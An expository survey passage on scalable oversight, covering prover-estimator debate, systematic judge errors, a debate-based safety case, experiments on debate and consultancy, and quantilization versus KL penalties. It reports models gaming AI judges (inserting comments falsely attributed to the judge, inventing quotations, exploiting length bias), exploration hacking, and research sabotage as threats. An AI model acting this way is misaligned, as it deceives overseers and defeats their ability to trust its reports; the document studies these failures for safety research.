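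*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) accepts roughly this limit. It gives protocols in which a debater with limited computing power can win by arguing for the correct answer, but the debaters must write out the complete argument in a form people can judge. That may be impossible for hard questions. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the version of a computation people can follow may be far too long to write, even when the version an AI system can follow is short.

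### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that a flaw nobody can find counts against the person making the argument. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true and doesn't have to identify a false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low, and the next round concerns that subclaim. She earns a reward only if she is right about the direction of his error, and a larger error earns her more. Human judgement settles the last round.

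Suppose Alice divides a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob can tell which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. The subclaim Alice picks to challenge him on is probably true, so his estimate is off by only 0.1. If she obfuscates again in the next round, his error falls to about 0.01. Bob can doubt the whole claim without finding its flaw, and Alice gains almost nothing by challenging his doubts.

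Bob could also reject good arguments in the same way, by doubting every subclaim a little. The protocol therefore works only for *stable* arguments, whose conclusions don't depend on small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies find a drug effective. If two thirds of the studies do, a quarter of those must be overturned before the majority disappears. The claim is 4-stable, so a 1% chance of error in each study means at most a 4% chance of error in the conclusion. A chain of 100 steps, all of which must be true, is only 100-stable. If each step has a 1% chance of error and exactly one step always fails, the conclusion is always wrong. Repeatedly dividing the chain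 in half doesn't avoid this, because each division can double the error again.

For a debate with d levels of subclaims below the original question, the main theorem states that

- an honest Alice who can answer every subclaim and whose argument is ρ-stable has an expected payoff of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, whatever Bob does;
- for any Alice, there is a Bob who holds her average payoff to at most P(Alice's answer is correct)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η.

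Here η is a margin that Bob can shrink by using more computation. When Bob is good enough, Alice's average payoff can approach 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ only if her answers are nearly always correct. A developer could therefore tell from the score whether training had worked, which was impossible with the reward models in the previous section.

The second guarantee doesn't require stability. If Alice's argument is unstable, she tends to lose even when she is right, so instability makes the protocol less useful without making it less safe. How much less useful depends on how many important questions have stable arguments, which nobody knows. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that people should distrust conclusions that depend delicately on many imprecise judgements. This is reasonable for legal or scientific evidence, but less reassuring for long technical arguments in which a single mistake invalidates the result.

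The theorem also shows only that a suitable Bob exists, not that training will find him. The bound on his size is proportional to 1/η², and η must be smaller than the payoff it is meant to measure. If ρ is 4 and d is 5, that payoff is 1/4,096, so the 1/η² factor is more than 16 million. The bound also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each round. In practice, a much smaller Bob may be enough, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

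An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by the definition of stability. The July 2026 version corrects it. Both versions treat human judgement in the last round as the standard of truth, so neither protects against a judge who is wrong.

### When the judge is wrong

Random mistakes by judges tend to average out over many debates, but a debater can learn to rely on systematic ones. Irving and colleagues worried in 2018 about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether it fits one's prior beliefs rather than by its logic. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob's refutation may rest on premises that both debaters know to be true but the judge rejects. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues also warn in *Confirmation Bias* (2026) that evaluators' biases can produce systematic errors in methods of this kind.

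Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, starts from the modest assumption that judges are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, though nobody knows which ones. He then lets Bob overrule the judge on any set of questions that makes up no more than ε of the total. Alice can win only if her argument would survive errors on the most damaging set Bob could choose. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, she wins exactly when such an argument exists. Irving is less sure what happens when their computing power is limited.

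The total has to be taken over some distribution of questions, which could be the questions people normally face or the ones trained debaters put to the judge at the end of their debates. Suppose that judges are wrong on 1% of natural questions. If training makes the questions they get wrong 50 times as common, judges will be wrong half the time, and if it makes them 100 times as common, judges will always be wrong, even though they judge each question as well as before. These factors of 50 and 100 are again density ratios. Irving makes the same point without numbers, saying that weird behavior by debaters could concentrate the questions in the small region where people fail.

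Developers can observe the questions that trained debaters ask, though they may not know the natural distribution of questions well. In an online discussion, Irving suggested assuming that people are mostly right on a natural distribution and looking for protocols that report uncertainty when a debate leads too far from it. The judge's ruling would then count only where there was some reason to trust it.

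Wei Dai, a commenter on Irving's post, asked how anyone could measure ε for questions whose answers nobody can check. Irving replied that in some cases larger and more expert teams could provide better answers for comparison. Otherwise, developers might raise ε until the system stopped making progress on its tasks and then lower it slightly. He admitted that this isn't a great option. It bases the safety margin on how large ε can be while the system still makes progress, instead of on how often judges are wrong.

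Wei Dai also suspected that Bob's power to overrule might be too strong. The questions relevant to any one topic may make up much less than ε of all questions. If Bob chooses his set after hearing the topic, he can overrule the judge on all of them, and Alice loses even when she is right. Debate would then be safe but useless. The problem would be worst for new and specialized topics, which are rare in any natural distribution and which people are likely to want AI advice on.

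### The debate safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outlined one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company. The main danger they consider is that the system sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results. Their argument has four claims:

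1. Training has made the system about as good at the debate game as it can be.
2. A system that plays the game this well gives wrong answers only rarely.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate low while the system is in use.
4. The setting is one in which a small number of errors can't cause a disaster.

The second claim depends on good human input, which means that people, or the models that imitate them as judges, must reward correct answers reliably enough "over the relevant distribution of human-judged queries". The ruling must therefore be a valid proxy on the questions that trained debaters bring to the judge, which may be very different from the questions used to test judges.

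UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, also published the case as a post, which compares debate with an ideal process that would be impractical to run. In that process, the debaters produce every possible argument and counterargument, and judges rule on all of them. Debate is meant to reach the same result by following a single path through the arguments. But if the judges have systematic biases, the ideal process can also be wrong, and a debate that approximates it perfectly will reproduce its errors. Continued training doesn't remove these errors, because it corrects a system that drifts away from what the judges reward but doesn't correct the judges themselves.

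The post suggests gathering evidence that human input is good by running trial debates in fields such as mathematics, where researchers can compare rulings with known answers. According to the post, the results may not carry over to questions that can't be checked, where people may have unnoticed biases, and this will probably be one of the hardest parts of the case to establish.

Buhl and colleagues reduce the problem by limiting the system to technical questions about AI research and excluding value judgements. This keeps it closer to questions where what counts as "good" is settled and people have fewer biases. But a technical subject is not enough to ensure good human input. The 2026 paper, which Buhl, Pfau and Irving helped write, finds that alignment research involves many tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

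The case also needs evidence that the debaters aren't holding back. In *exploration hacking*, a system avoids trying certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them. A debater might never use a good counterargument, to keep people from learning it. The judge could then miss a flaw that the debater could have pointed out and the judge would have understood. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet has a robust way to rule this out, and they don't think current techniques can support a strong safety case.

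### Driving people out of distribution

A commenter on UK AISI's post worried that the arrangement would drive its judges out of distribution, gradually or suddenly, by accident or on purpose. A judge might give a confused answer to a kind of question no one has considered before. Answering it well might require philosophical reflection, which is how people usually deal with unfamiliar questions but can take them a very long time. A debater might also find a strange input that manipulates the judge, much as users find prompts that get around a chatbot's restrictions.

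Someone suggested keeping the questions similar when the system is in use and continuing to train the simulated judges. The commenter replied that the problem can already arise while the debaters are being trained. This seems right, because training leads them to look for unusual arguments. Another reader expected two superhuman debaters to end up in a "manipulation tug-of-war on the judge". Someone answered that recursive debate gives honesty a better chance than ordinary human debate, since a debater can lose on a single inconsistency and can't hide it among other claims, but was unsure whether this would be enough.

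Irving broadly shared the concern about unfamiliar questions and compared them to the limits of Newtonian physics. Physicists had tested Newtonian physics only at certain speeds and scales, and began to see its limits long before they had relativity or quantum theory. Similarly, debaters might convince a judge that a question lies outside the range where people's current ideas have been tested, even if they could never convince the judge of the better theory. The judge would then decline to answer.

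The commenter doubted that people could mark the limits of their philosophical ideas so clearly. People easily accept wrong philosophical arguments and are then hard to talk out of them, so a judge may feel most confident in the cases that call for caution. Another participant separated questions whose true answers are hard to find from questions that have no true answer until people decide what they want, and put ethics in the second group. Better debates could help with the first kind, but the second has no settled V for the judge's ruling to match, even with a more capable opponent.

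Irving acknowledged that declining to answer also has a drawback, because the AI systems might know the better theory while people still could not use it. He thought people could manage with that limit unless they needed the better theory to succeed, for example because competing AI systems were already acting on it.

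## What experiments show about judges under optimization

If training debaters drives judges out of distribution, judges should become less accurate as debaters get better at winning. Researchers can test this by optimizing a system for a judge's approval and comparing the judge's rulings with known answers. *Judge accuracy* is how often the ruling is right, and *answer accuracy* is how often the system's answer is right. Most studies compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one system argues for an answer with no opponent.

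### Stories the judge can't read

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used questions about science-fiction stories, each with a right answer and a tempting wrong one. Two copies of a language model read the story and argued for opposite answers over three rounds. The judge couldn't read the story, but software marked which of the debaters' quotations were genuine.

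| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed it would score 50%.

Khan and colleagues then made the debaters more persuasive, mainly by sampling up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. They ranked 20 debaters, built from four language models, by win rate. Judges were more accurate with the higher-ranked debaters, because persuasiveness helped a debater more when its assigned answer was right. More persuasive consultants, however, made judges less accurate.

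This is encouraging for debate, but the choice of language model affected the rankings more than anything else. Much of the trend therefore reflects differences between weak and strong models rather than increasing optimization of one model. The consultancy result has a weakness too, because the AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time, according to *Empirical Progress on Debate*.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, addressed both problems. They adjusted a GPT-4-Turbo judge so that its confidence matched how often it was right. They then trained one small model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, to win debates against itself, using the judge's confidence as the reward. Judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points over this training. It did not rise similarly when they trained a consultant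 to persuade the same judge.

Arnesen and colleagues also let the judge read two consultants' cases side by side. This closed most of the gap between consultancy and debate, so much of debate's advantage seems to come from hearing both sides. But judge accuracy didn't rise as the consultants became more skilled, perhaps because neither consultant could respond to the other's case.

Both studies relied on a text that the judge couldn't see. An earlier paper led by Zachary Kenton, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), also covered mathematics, code and logic, where the judge can see the whole problem. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes the earlier paper's results on those tasks as weak or null.

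### Training against a frozen judge

The most direct evidence comes from Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training.

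In the baseline, the model played Alice, who wrote a solution. Her reward was the fraction of the judge's eight votes that accepted it. In debate, the same model also played Bob, who criticized Alice's solution and received the remaining fraction as his reward. In both setups, Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers only to measure the results, not to set rewards.

The researchers tracked the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness. This correlation is similar to the r in Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of a proxy, but it is measured on the policy as it changes during training instead of on the base policy.

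Without Bob, Alice's reward rose while her answer accuracy and the judge's correlation with the truth both fell. Alice learned to insert comments falsely attributed to the judge or Bob. About 90% of her solutions contained them when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. Ordinary solutions would rarely contain such comments, so testing the judge on ordinary solutions couldn't have revealed the weakness. This fits earlier work by Wen and colleagues (2024), which Arnesen and colleagues cite as evidence that training on human feedback can teach models to mislead evaluators on complex tasks.

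With Bob, the judge's correlation with the truth stayed stable for much longer. Answer accuracy held near its peak of 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the correct answers.

The comparison isn't quite even, because debate used a learning rate four times lower and only half of each batch trained Alice to write solutions. At the same number of steps, she had probably been under less optimization pressure. But slower training is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because matches between earlier and later versions of the players suggest that both had mostly stopped improving about 40% of the way through training, and answer accuracy held up after that.

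Debate also worked only when Bob's critiques had a length limit. In preliminary runs without one, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favored longer critiques. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them.

This is good evidence for the commenter's claim that debate can goodhart. The opponent exploited the judge instead of protecting it. The word limit worked, but someone had to notice the problem before adding it, which is easier when the right answers are known. When they aren't, a critic that wins nearly every debate might simply be a good critic.

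Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Bob then learned to invent quotations and falsely accuse Alice of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed him. Giving Alice a rebuttal slowed the judge's decline and raised answer accuracy almost to the level the normal judge had achieved with a single critique. But her rebuttals relied on bold text, capital letters and accusations, so the better results didn't mean the players were arguing as the designers had hoped.

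Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on easier problems. As Kenton and colleagues describe it, answer accuracy rose even as the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. These two results are compatible. Suppose 80% of Alice's answers are right, and after Bob's objections, right answers win 10% of the time and wrong answers win 2% of the time. The judge is then correct only about 28% of the time, but training still favors right answers because they win five times as often as wrong ones. This might be acceptable to a developer who only wants better opening answers, but not to one who relies on the judge's rulings.

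### Selecting arguments instead of training

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, varied optimization pressure without training any models. For each question, it sampled 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, which took about 52,500 model calls. It then calculated which solutions a judge would favor if each side chose the best of n options. The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the debater and a weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, as the judge, with 28 questions on programming, formal proofs and visual puzzles.

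When the judge saw solutions without a critique, stronger selection raised the win rate but lowered answer accuracy on programming questions, while on visual puzzles it raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Adding a critique reduced the loss of accuracy on programming and proofs. A rebuttal helped further on programming and puzzles but lowered accuracy on proofs.

Choosing the most damaging critiques, instead of typical ones, made no measurable difference. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, however, a critic that didn't train alongside Alice did no better than the baseline, and they concluded that training the two together was essential. A difference in optimization pressure could explain the differing results. An untrained critic may be good enough while Alice's solutions are still fairly ordinary, but after long training she may learn to exploit it. Arcadia Alignment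 similarly suggests that a stronger critic may help only once the solutions exploit the weaker one. Some of its accuracy curves with a critic were already starting to bend downwards.

Elasky and colleagues tested when a critic helps a judge, without optimizing the critic. They used five pairs of models on programming and visual puzzles, and the judge could see the whole problem. In three pairs, the critic made the judge better at telling right answers from wrong, mainly by stopping it from accepting wrong ones. The critic in those pairs was better than the judge at recognizing correct answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked far less when it had a critic.

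Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. But if they are right that debate is useful when the judge checks the arguments, optimization could make it less useful, because a critic rewarded for winning has a reason to make arguments that the judge will accept without checking.

### People as judges

Results with AI judges may not carry over to people. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological subjects, such as mirror life. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters. About half of the judges started with a false general belief about the subject. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single consultant made no significant difference. Results with AI judges were mixed. In one setting,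 debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

Carro and colleagues found larger gains when people combined their judgments by weighted voting, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Voting could help against mistakes that differ from person to person, but not against a tactic that works on nearly everyone.

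In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested such tactics. They generated 68 debates about who committed the crime in four detective stories. In most of them, one side used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or *anchoring*, which exploits people's tendency to give too much weight to what they hear first. Each of 369 people judged one debate. The tactics shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2) towards the side that used them. The study was too small to establish an effect for any single tactic.

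Liu and colleagues told the models which tactics to use, so the study doesn't show that models would discover them through training. But they did some selection for persuasion, keeping a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction. Selecting debates by human verdicts instead might have produced a larger effect.

Only one side used a tactic in each debate. If both debaters learned the same tactics, as they probably would when one model plays both roles, the effects might partly cancel, but the rulings would still be unreliable. People identified the culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, so overall they did little better than guessing. Each story had a fixed speaking order, so some of that difference may come from the stories themselves.

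### Persuasion without an opponent

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people how far they agreed with a British policy proposal, then had them discuss it by text with an AI system or a human persuader. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and spent an average of eight paid hours preparing. The debaters moved people's agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a conversation about something else. The AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

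The AI systems' advantage seems to come from volume. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system to human length and speed, it did no better than elite debaters who had practiced against it. Conversations with more checkable claims persuaded people more, and the total number of these claims predicted the effect better than the number of accurate ones. People's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false.

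These conversations were closer to consultancy than to debate, because nobody challenged the AI system. The participants also gave opinions on policy rather than trying to identify a correct answer, so the experiment doesn't show that an AI debater could defend a false answer against an equally able opponent.

Kosoy's argument is strongest when the base distribution consists of human debaters, but AI systems already argue at a volume and speed that no human debater in the experiment matched, which weakens one reason for confidence. An opponent may run out of space before refuting every claim, which is a problem if judges respond more to the number of claims than to their accuracy. Word limits reduce this problem, as they did for Kenton and colleagues, but they also make subtle mistakes harder to explain.

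### Why these designs don't settle the question

To measure accuracy, researchers need questions with known answers, such as those in mathematics, but these are the kinds of question where bad answers are least likely to survive a debate. Kenton and colleagues warn that persuasive arguments may be much harder to distinguish from sound ones where no objective answer exists. *When does debate help a weak judge?* describes abandoning several datasets because their supposedly known answers were often wrong, and others because the models could already solve nearly every question.

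Another limitation of hidden-text experiments is that the debaters' advantage comes from being able to read the story. A genuine quotation gives the judge part of that advantage, much as revealing a pixel does in Irving and colleagues' game with photographs. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) also used this kind of hidden story. A more capable AI system's advantage may instead lie in reasoning that people can't follow, where no quotation would settle the dispute and an obfuscated argument could hide its mistake.

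The optimization in most of these studies was also weak. Choosing the best of 16 arguments moves each argument at most 1.84 nats from the base distribution, and choosing from 20 moves it at most 2.05. In OpenAI's reinforcement learning experiments, the true objective typically began to fall only at about 10 nats. The tasks and methods differ too much for a direct comparison, but a proxy that later fails can look as good over the first two nats as one that never fails. Kenton and colleagues applied stronger pressure through training, but the number of training steps doesn't measure how far the transcripts moved from the base distribution.

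In a progress update on debate, Anthropic (2023) described training a judge on questions with known answers and a fixed population of debaters. The judge may be less accurate once further training changes how the debaters argue.

### An experiment that would test the claim

A better experiment would first measure a judge's accuracy on debates between untrained systems, which are the validated transcripts. Researchers would then freeze the judge and train the debaters in stages, saving a version at each stage and running it on the same set of new questions. They would train consultants the same way for comparison. Two debaters that improve together may each keep winning half their debates, so researchers would measure persuasiveness by matching each version against earlier ones.

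At every stage, they would also measure how far the new transcripts have moved from the validated ones. They could use the KL divergence between the starting model and the trained model, though some of this divergence will reflect harmless changes in wording. They could also train a classifier to distinguish validated transcripts from new ones. If it is trained on equal numbers of both and gives a transcript a 99% chance of being new, the estimated density ratio of new to validated transcripts at that point is 0.99/0.01, or 99.

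Measuring a judge's accuracy separately on ordinary and strange transcripts would help researchers identify why its overall accuracy fell. Suppose a judge is right about 90% of ordinary transcripts and 50% of strange ones, and that 2% of the validated transcripts are strange. Its overall accuracy is 89.2%. If training makes half of the transcripts strange, overall accuracy drops to 70%, although the judge is still right about 90% of the ordinary ones. Overall accuracy could also drop to 70% because the debaters had become more misleading in every kind of transcript. Only the first case fits the claim that optimization moves debate out of the region where the judge is reliable.

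Training also makes debaters more capable, which could raise or lower judges' accuracy. Researchers could control for this by training a second group of debaters on correct answers instead of judges' rulings until it solves problems as well as the first. If judges are less accurate only with the debaters trained to win, greater ability isn't the cause.

The questions should be ones that researchers can eventually settle but that neither the judge nor the debaters can look up, such as how an unpublished experiment turned out. People should judge a sample of debates at each stage, since the studies with AI judges may not predict how people would rule.

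If the commenter is right, judge accuracy in debate should fall beyond some distance from the validated transcripts. If debate accuracy stays level at distances where accuracy in consultancy has already fallen, the opponent is protecting the judge, at least up to the greatest distance tested.

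## Quantilization and what it guarantees

If judges become unreliable when debates differ too much from ordinary ones, one precaution is to limit in advance how far optimization can go. A *quantilizer* does this by choosing at random from the better options instead of always taking the best one. Jessica Taylor proposed it in a paper for a 2016 workshop while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes her paper.

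### How a quantilizer chooses

A q-quantilizer needs a proxy U, a base distribution that gives each action a some probability B(a), and a fraction q between 0 and 1. It works in three steps:

1. Rank the actions by U, or by expected U if their results are uncertain.
2. Go down the ranking from the top until the combined base probability of the actions reaches q.
3. Choose one of those actions at random, in proportion to its base probability.

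A 0.1-quantilizer therefore picks from the top 10% of what the base distribution produces. With q = 1, it samples from the whole base distribution. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximizer, though only over actions the base distribution could produce. If the base distribution describes what a person would do in the agent's position, the quantilizer is a compromise between imitating that person and maximizing U.

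As a formula, the quantilizer's probability Q(a) of choosing an action is

- B(a)/q if the action ranks above the cutoff
- 0 if it ranks below the cutoff
- (B(a)/q) × (q − B₊)/B₌ if it is exactly at the cutoff.

B₊ is the total base probability of the actions above the cutoff, and B₌ is the total base probability of the actions tied at the cutoff. This closed form comes from *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) and avoids breaking ties arbitrarily.

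When q isn't too small, an agent can estimate the cutoff from a large sample and then draw actions until one scores above it. This takes 1/q draws on average, which is practical when q is 0.01 (100 draws) but impractical when q is one in a billion. *Quantilization*, an entry on the rationality and AI forum LessWrong, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

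MIRI presents quantilization as a formal version of *satisficing*, which means accepting any option that is good enough. A plain satisficer has no particular reason to choose randomly among acceptable options, so it might pick a strange plan every time. It might also build a maximizer, since maximizing is a very effective way to get a good enough result. A quantilizer will rarely do either if both are rare under the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking a random apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The chosen apple is very likely safe even if nobody has inspected any of them.

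### The guarantee

A quantilizer never makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution. The first two lines of the formula show this. In the third, (q − B₊)/B₌ is at most 1 because the tied actions bring the total to at least q.

Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative and that the proxy leaves out. MIRI's example is a system that trades on the stock market to make money, with no regard for whether it causes a crash. The quantilizer's expected cost is

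E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ Σ (B(a)/q) c(a) = (1/q) × E_B[c].

A 0.1-quantilizer therefore causes at most 10 times as much harm, on average, as sampling from the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times as much. If human traders cause a crash on one day in a million, a 0.01-quantilizer that imitates them for a day has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing one.

The designer only needs grounds for believing that actions drawn from the base distribution have low expected cost, and doesn't have to write the cost down or even know what it is. Checking the base distribution is much easier than checking every action a maximizer might discover.

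### Why no other policy does better

Suppose a designer requires a policy P to meet this guarantee for every non-negative cost. One such cost is 1 for a single action a and 0 for all others. Its expected value is P(a) under the policy and B(a) under the base distribution, so the guarantee requires P(a) ≤ B(a)/q. The same argument applies to every action, so requiring the guarantee for every cost is equivalent to capping every density ratio P(a)/B(a) at 1/q.

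The policy with the highest expected U under that cap assigns the best action as much probability as the cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. This policy is the q-quantilizer. Any other policy within the cap moves some probability from higher-ranked actions to lower-ranked or tied ones, which can't raise expected U.

Best-of-2 sampling, like a 0.5-quantilizer, never makes a plan more than twice as likely. In the example of the thousand plans, both choose a strange plan about 2% of the time, but best-of-2 reaches an average U of 67.7, while the quantilizer reaches 76.1.

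Taylor also derived the quantilizer by turning her limit on the average overestimate under the base distribution, here called k, into a game. The agent chooses a policy, and an adversary then puts the errors wherever they will do the most damage without exceeding k. The adversary's best move is to pile the whole error onto the action whose probability the policy has raised most. If that action is r times as likely as before, the average overestimate under the policy is rk, so the agent can only count on

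E_P[U] − rk.

For any given r, the quantilizer with q = 1/r makes the first term as large as possible. The best cautious policy is therefore always a quantilizer, and it guarantees an expected V of at least E_Q[U] − k/q. Lowering q raises both terms, so the agent has to find the q that maximizes the difference. If even that q guarantees less than doing nothing would achieve, the agent should do nothing.

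### The thousand plans under quantilization

In the running example, the ten strange plans have the highest proxy scores, so every quantilizer includes them.

| q | Average U | Average overestimate | Average V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.7 | 11.2 | 39.5 |
| 0.5 | 76.1 | 22.4 | 53.7 |
| 0.1 | 97.9 | 112 | −14.1 |
| 0.01 | 120 | 1,120 | −1,000 |

At q = 0.1, the quantilizer picks from 100 plans. Ten are strange, with an average V of −1,000, and the other 90 are the best ordinary plans, with an average V of about 95.5. The average V of all 100 is (90 × 95.5 − 10 × 1,000)/100, or about −14.

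The average overestimate equals the bound, 11.2/q, in every row because all the errors fall on top-ranked plans, whose probability the quantilizer raises by the full factor of 1/q. If the strange plans scored 30 instead of 120, each would still be overrated by 1,030, but a 0.5-quantilizer would never choose one.

Average V peaks at about 53.9, when q is about 0.47. If q is below about 0.22, the quantilizer does worse than picking a plan at random. A planner who knew only that the average overestimate was 11.2 would choose the right q, because the guarantee is exact here. But a planner who believed it was 1 would choose a q of about 0.13, expect an average V of at least 88, and get about 7.5. Quantilization still requires the designer to know how wrong the proxy is, but only as one number, the average overestimate.

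Quantilization also selects above a threshold, so the earlier results for independent errors apply to it. The 1/q guarantee is useful because it also covers errors that depend on the plan, as they do here.

In debate, a quantilizer would limit selection in the way Kosoy's argument requires. In the earlier example, one candidate answer in a thousand was good and defensible, one in a million was bad but defensible, and the bad ones won slightly more often. With q = 0.001, the system gives a bad answer 0.1% of the time and a good one otherwise. With q = 0.0001, it gives a bad answer 1% of the time, and with q = 0.000001, it always does. A wide range of q values would work, but only if bad answers that survive debate are as rare as Kosoy assumes.

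### KL penalties

Developers who train language models against a reward model usually limit optimization by subtracting a penalty for KL divergence instead, maximizing E[U] − β × KL for some constant β. KL divergence is the average logarithm of the density ratio, so it can stay small while a few actions become far more likely.

A 0.1-quantilizer makes every action it might choose 10 times as likely as under the base distribution (ties aside). Its average density ratio is therefore 10, and its KL divergence is log 10, or about 2.3 nats. The table shows how often some other policy could take a harmful kind of action while staying within each of these limits.

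| Limit on the policy | If the base chance is 1% | If the base chance is one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Every density ratio at most 10 | 10% | 0.001% |
| Average density ratio at most 10 | 31% | 0.3% |
| KL divergence at most 2.3 nats | 64% | 20% |

The difference is greatest for rare disasters. A limit of 2.3 nats permits a policy that causes a one-in-a-million disaster a fifth of the time.

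Under a KL penalty, the size of the proxy scores also matters, while a quantilizer uses only their order. The policy that maximizes the penalized objective gives each action a probability proportional to B(a) × e^(U(a)/β). In the example of the thousand plans with β = 100, this policy chooses a strange plan 1.9% of the time, much like a 0.5-quantilizer. If the proxy had scored the strange plans at 1,200 instead of 120, the policy would choose one 99.9% of the time, while the quantilizer would still choose one only 2% of the time.

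Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved how little protection a KL penalty can give. Suppose that proxy scores under the base policy are heavy-tailed. Then for any target M, however high, and any ε > 0, however small, there is a policy with

E[U | π] > M and KL(π, base) < ε.

Such a policy makes extremely high scores slightly more probable than they are under the base distribution. Suppose the base probability of a score above x is 1/x³ for every x above 1. Scores above 10,000 then have a base probability of one in a trillion and average 15,000. A policy that produces them one time in a thousand raises the average score by about 15, with a KL divergence from the base distribution of only 0.02 nats. A policy that produces scores above a million one time in 100,000 achieves the same gain with a divergence of 0.0003 nats. The first policy makes its high scores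 a billion times as likely as they were, which a quantilizer could do only if q were a billionth or less.

If these extreme scores come from errors in the proxy, they may add no true utility. Kwa and colleagues show that when the errors are heavy-tailed and V is light-tailed, the proxy reward can grow without limit while V stays no higher than under the base policy. They call this catastrophic Goodhart. But if the errors and V are independent and both light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, weakening the penalty lets V grow without limit.

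The theorem shows that bad policies can satisfy the penalty, but not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues say the outcome depends on how training proceeds, and that a bounded or light-tailed reward function would prevent the problem. But bounding the reward has a drawback in finance, where returns are heavy-tailed, because a trading system with capped rewards could receive the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

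Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller one based on Pythia 1.4B, to see whether their scores have heavy tails. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model roughly followed a bell curve, as did the Pythia model's scores for random strings. Starling's scores for random strings were harder to classify. The researchers also ran an automated search for strings with unusually high scores, but it did not find a way to gain much average reward with a small KL divergence. A policy that produced the best of these strings 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average reward.

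This is reassuring about those two models. But the researchers inferred the tail of the error from measurements of the whole reward, and they searched only a tiny part of the possible strings. They also think the errors are probably not independent of V, in which case light tails don't guarantee a good result. They conclude that KL penalties alone can't explain why training on imperfect reward models has worked as well as it has.

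### Chi-squared penalties

A penalty based on the average density ratio is stricter than one based on its logarithm. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, recommend this kind of penalty, which uses the χ² that appeared in Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem. The reason is a standard inequality:

E_π[|U − V|] ≤ √( E_π[density ratio] × E_B[(U − V)²] ).

The proxy remains accurate on average under the new policy if its average squared error under the base distribution and the policy's average density ratio are both small. This guarantee suits current practice because developers already train reward models on samples from the base distribution, which is a way to make the squared error small.

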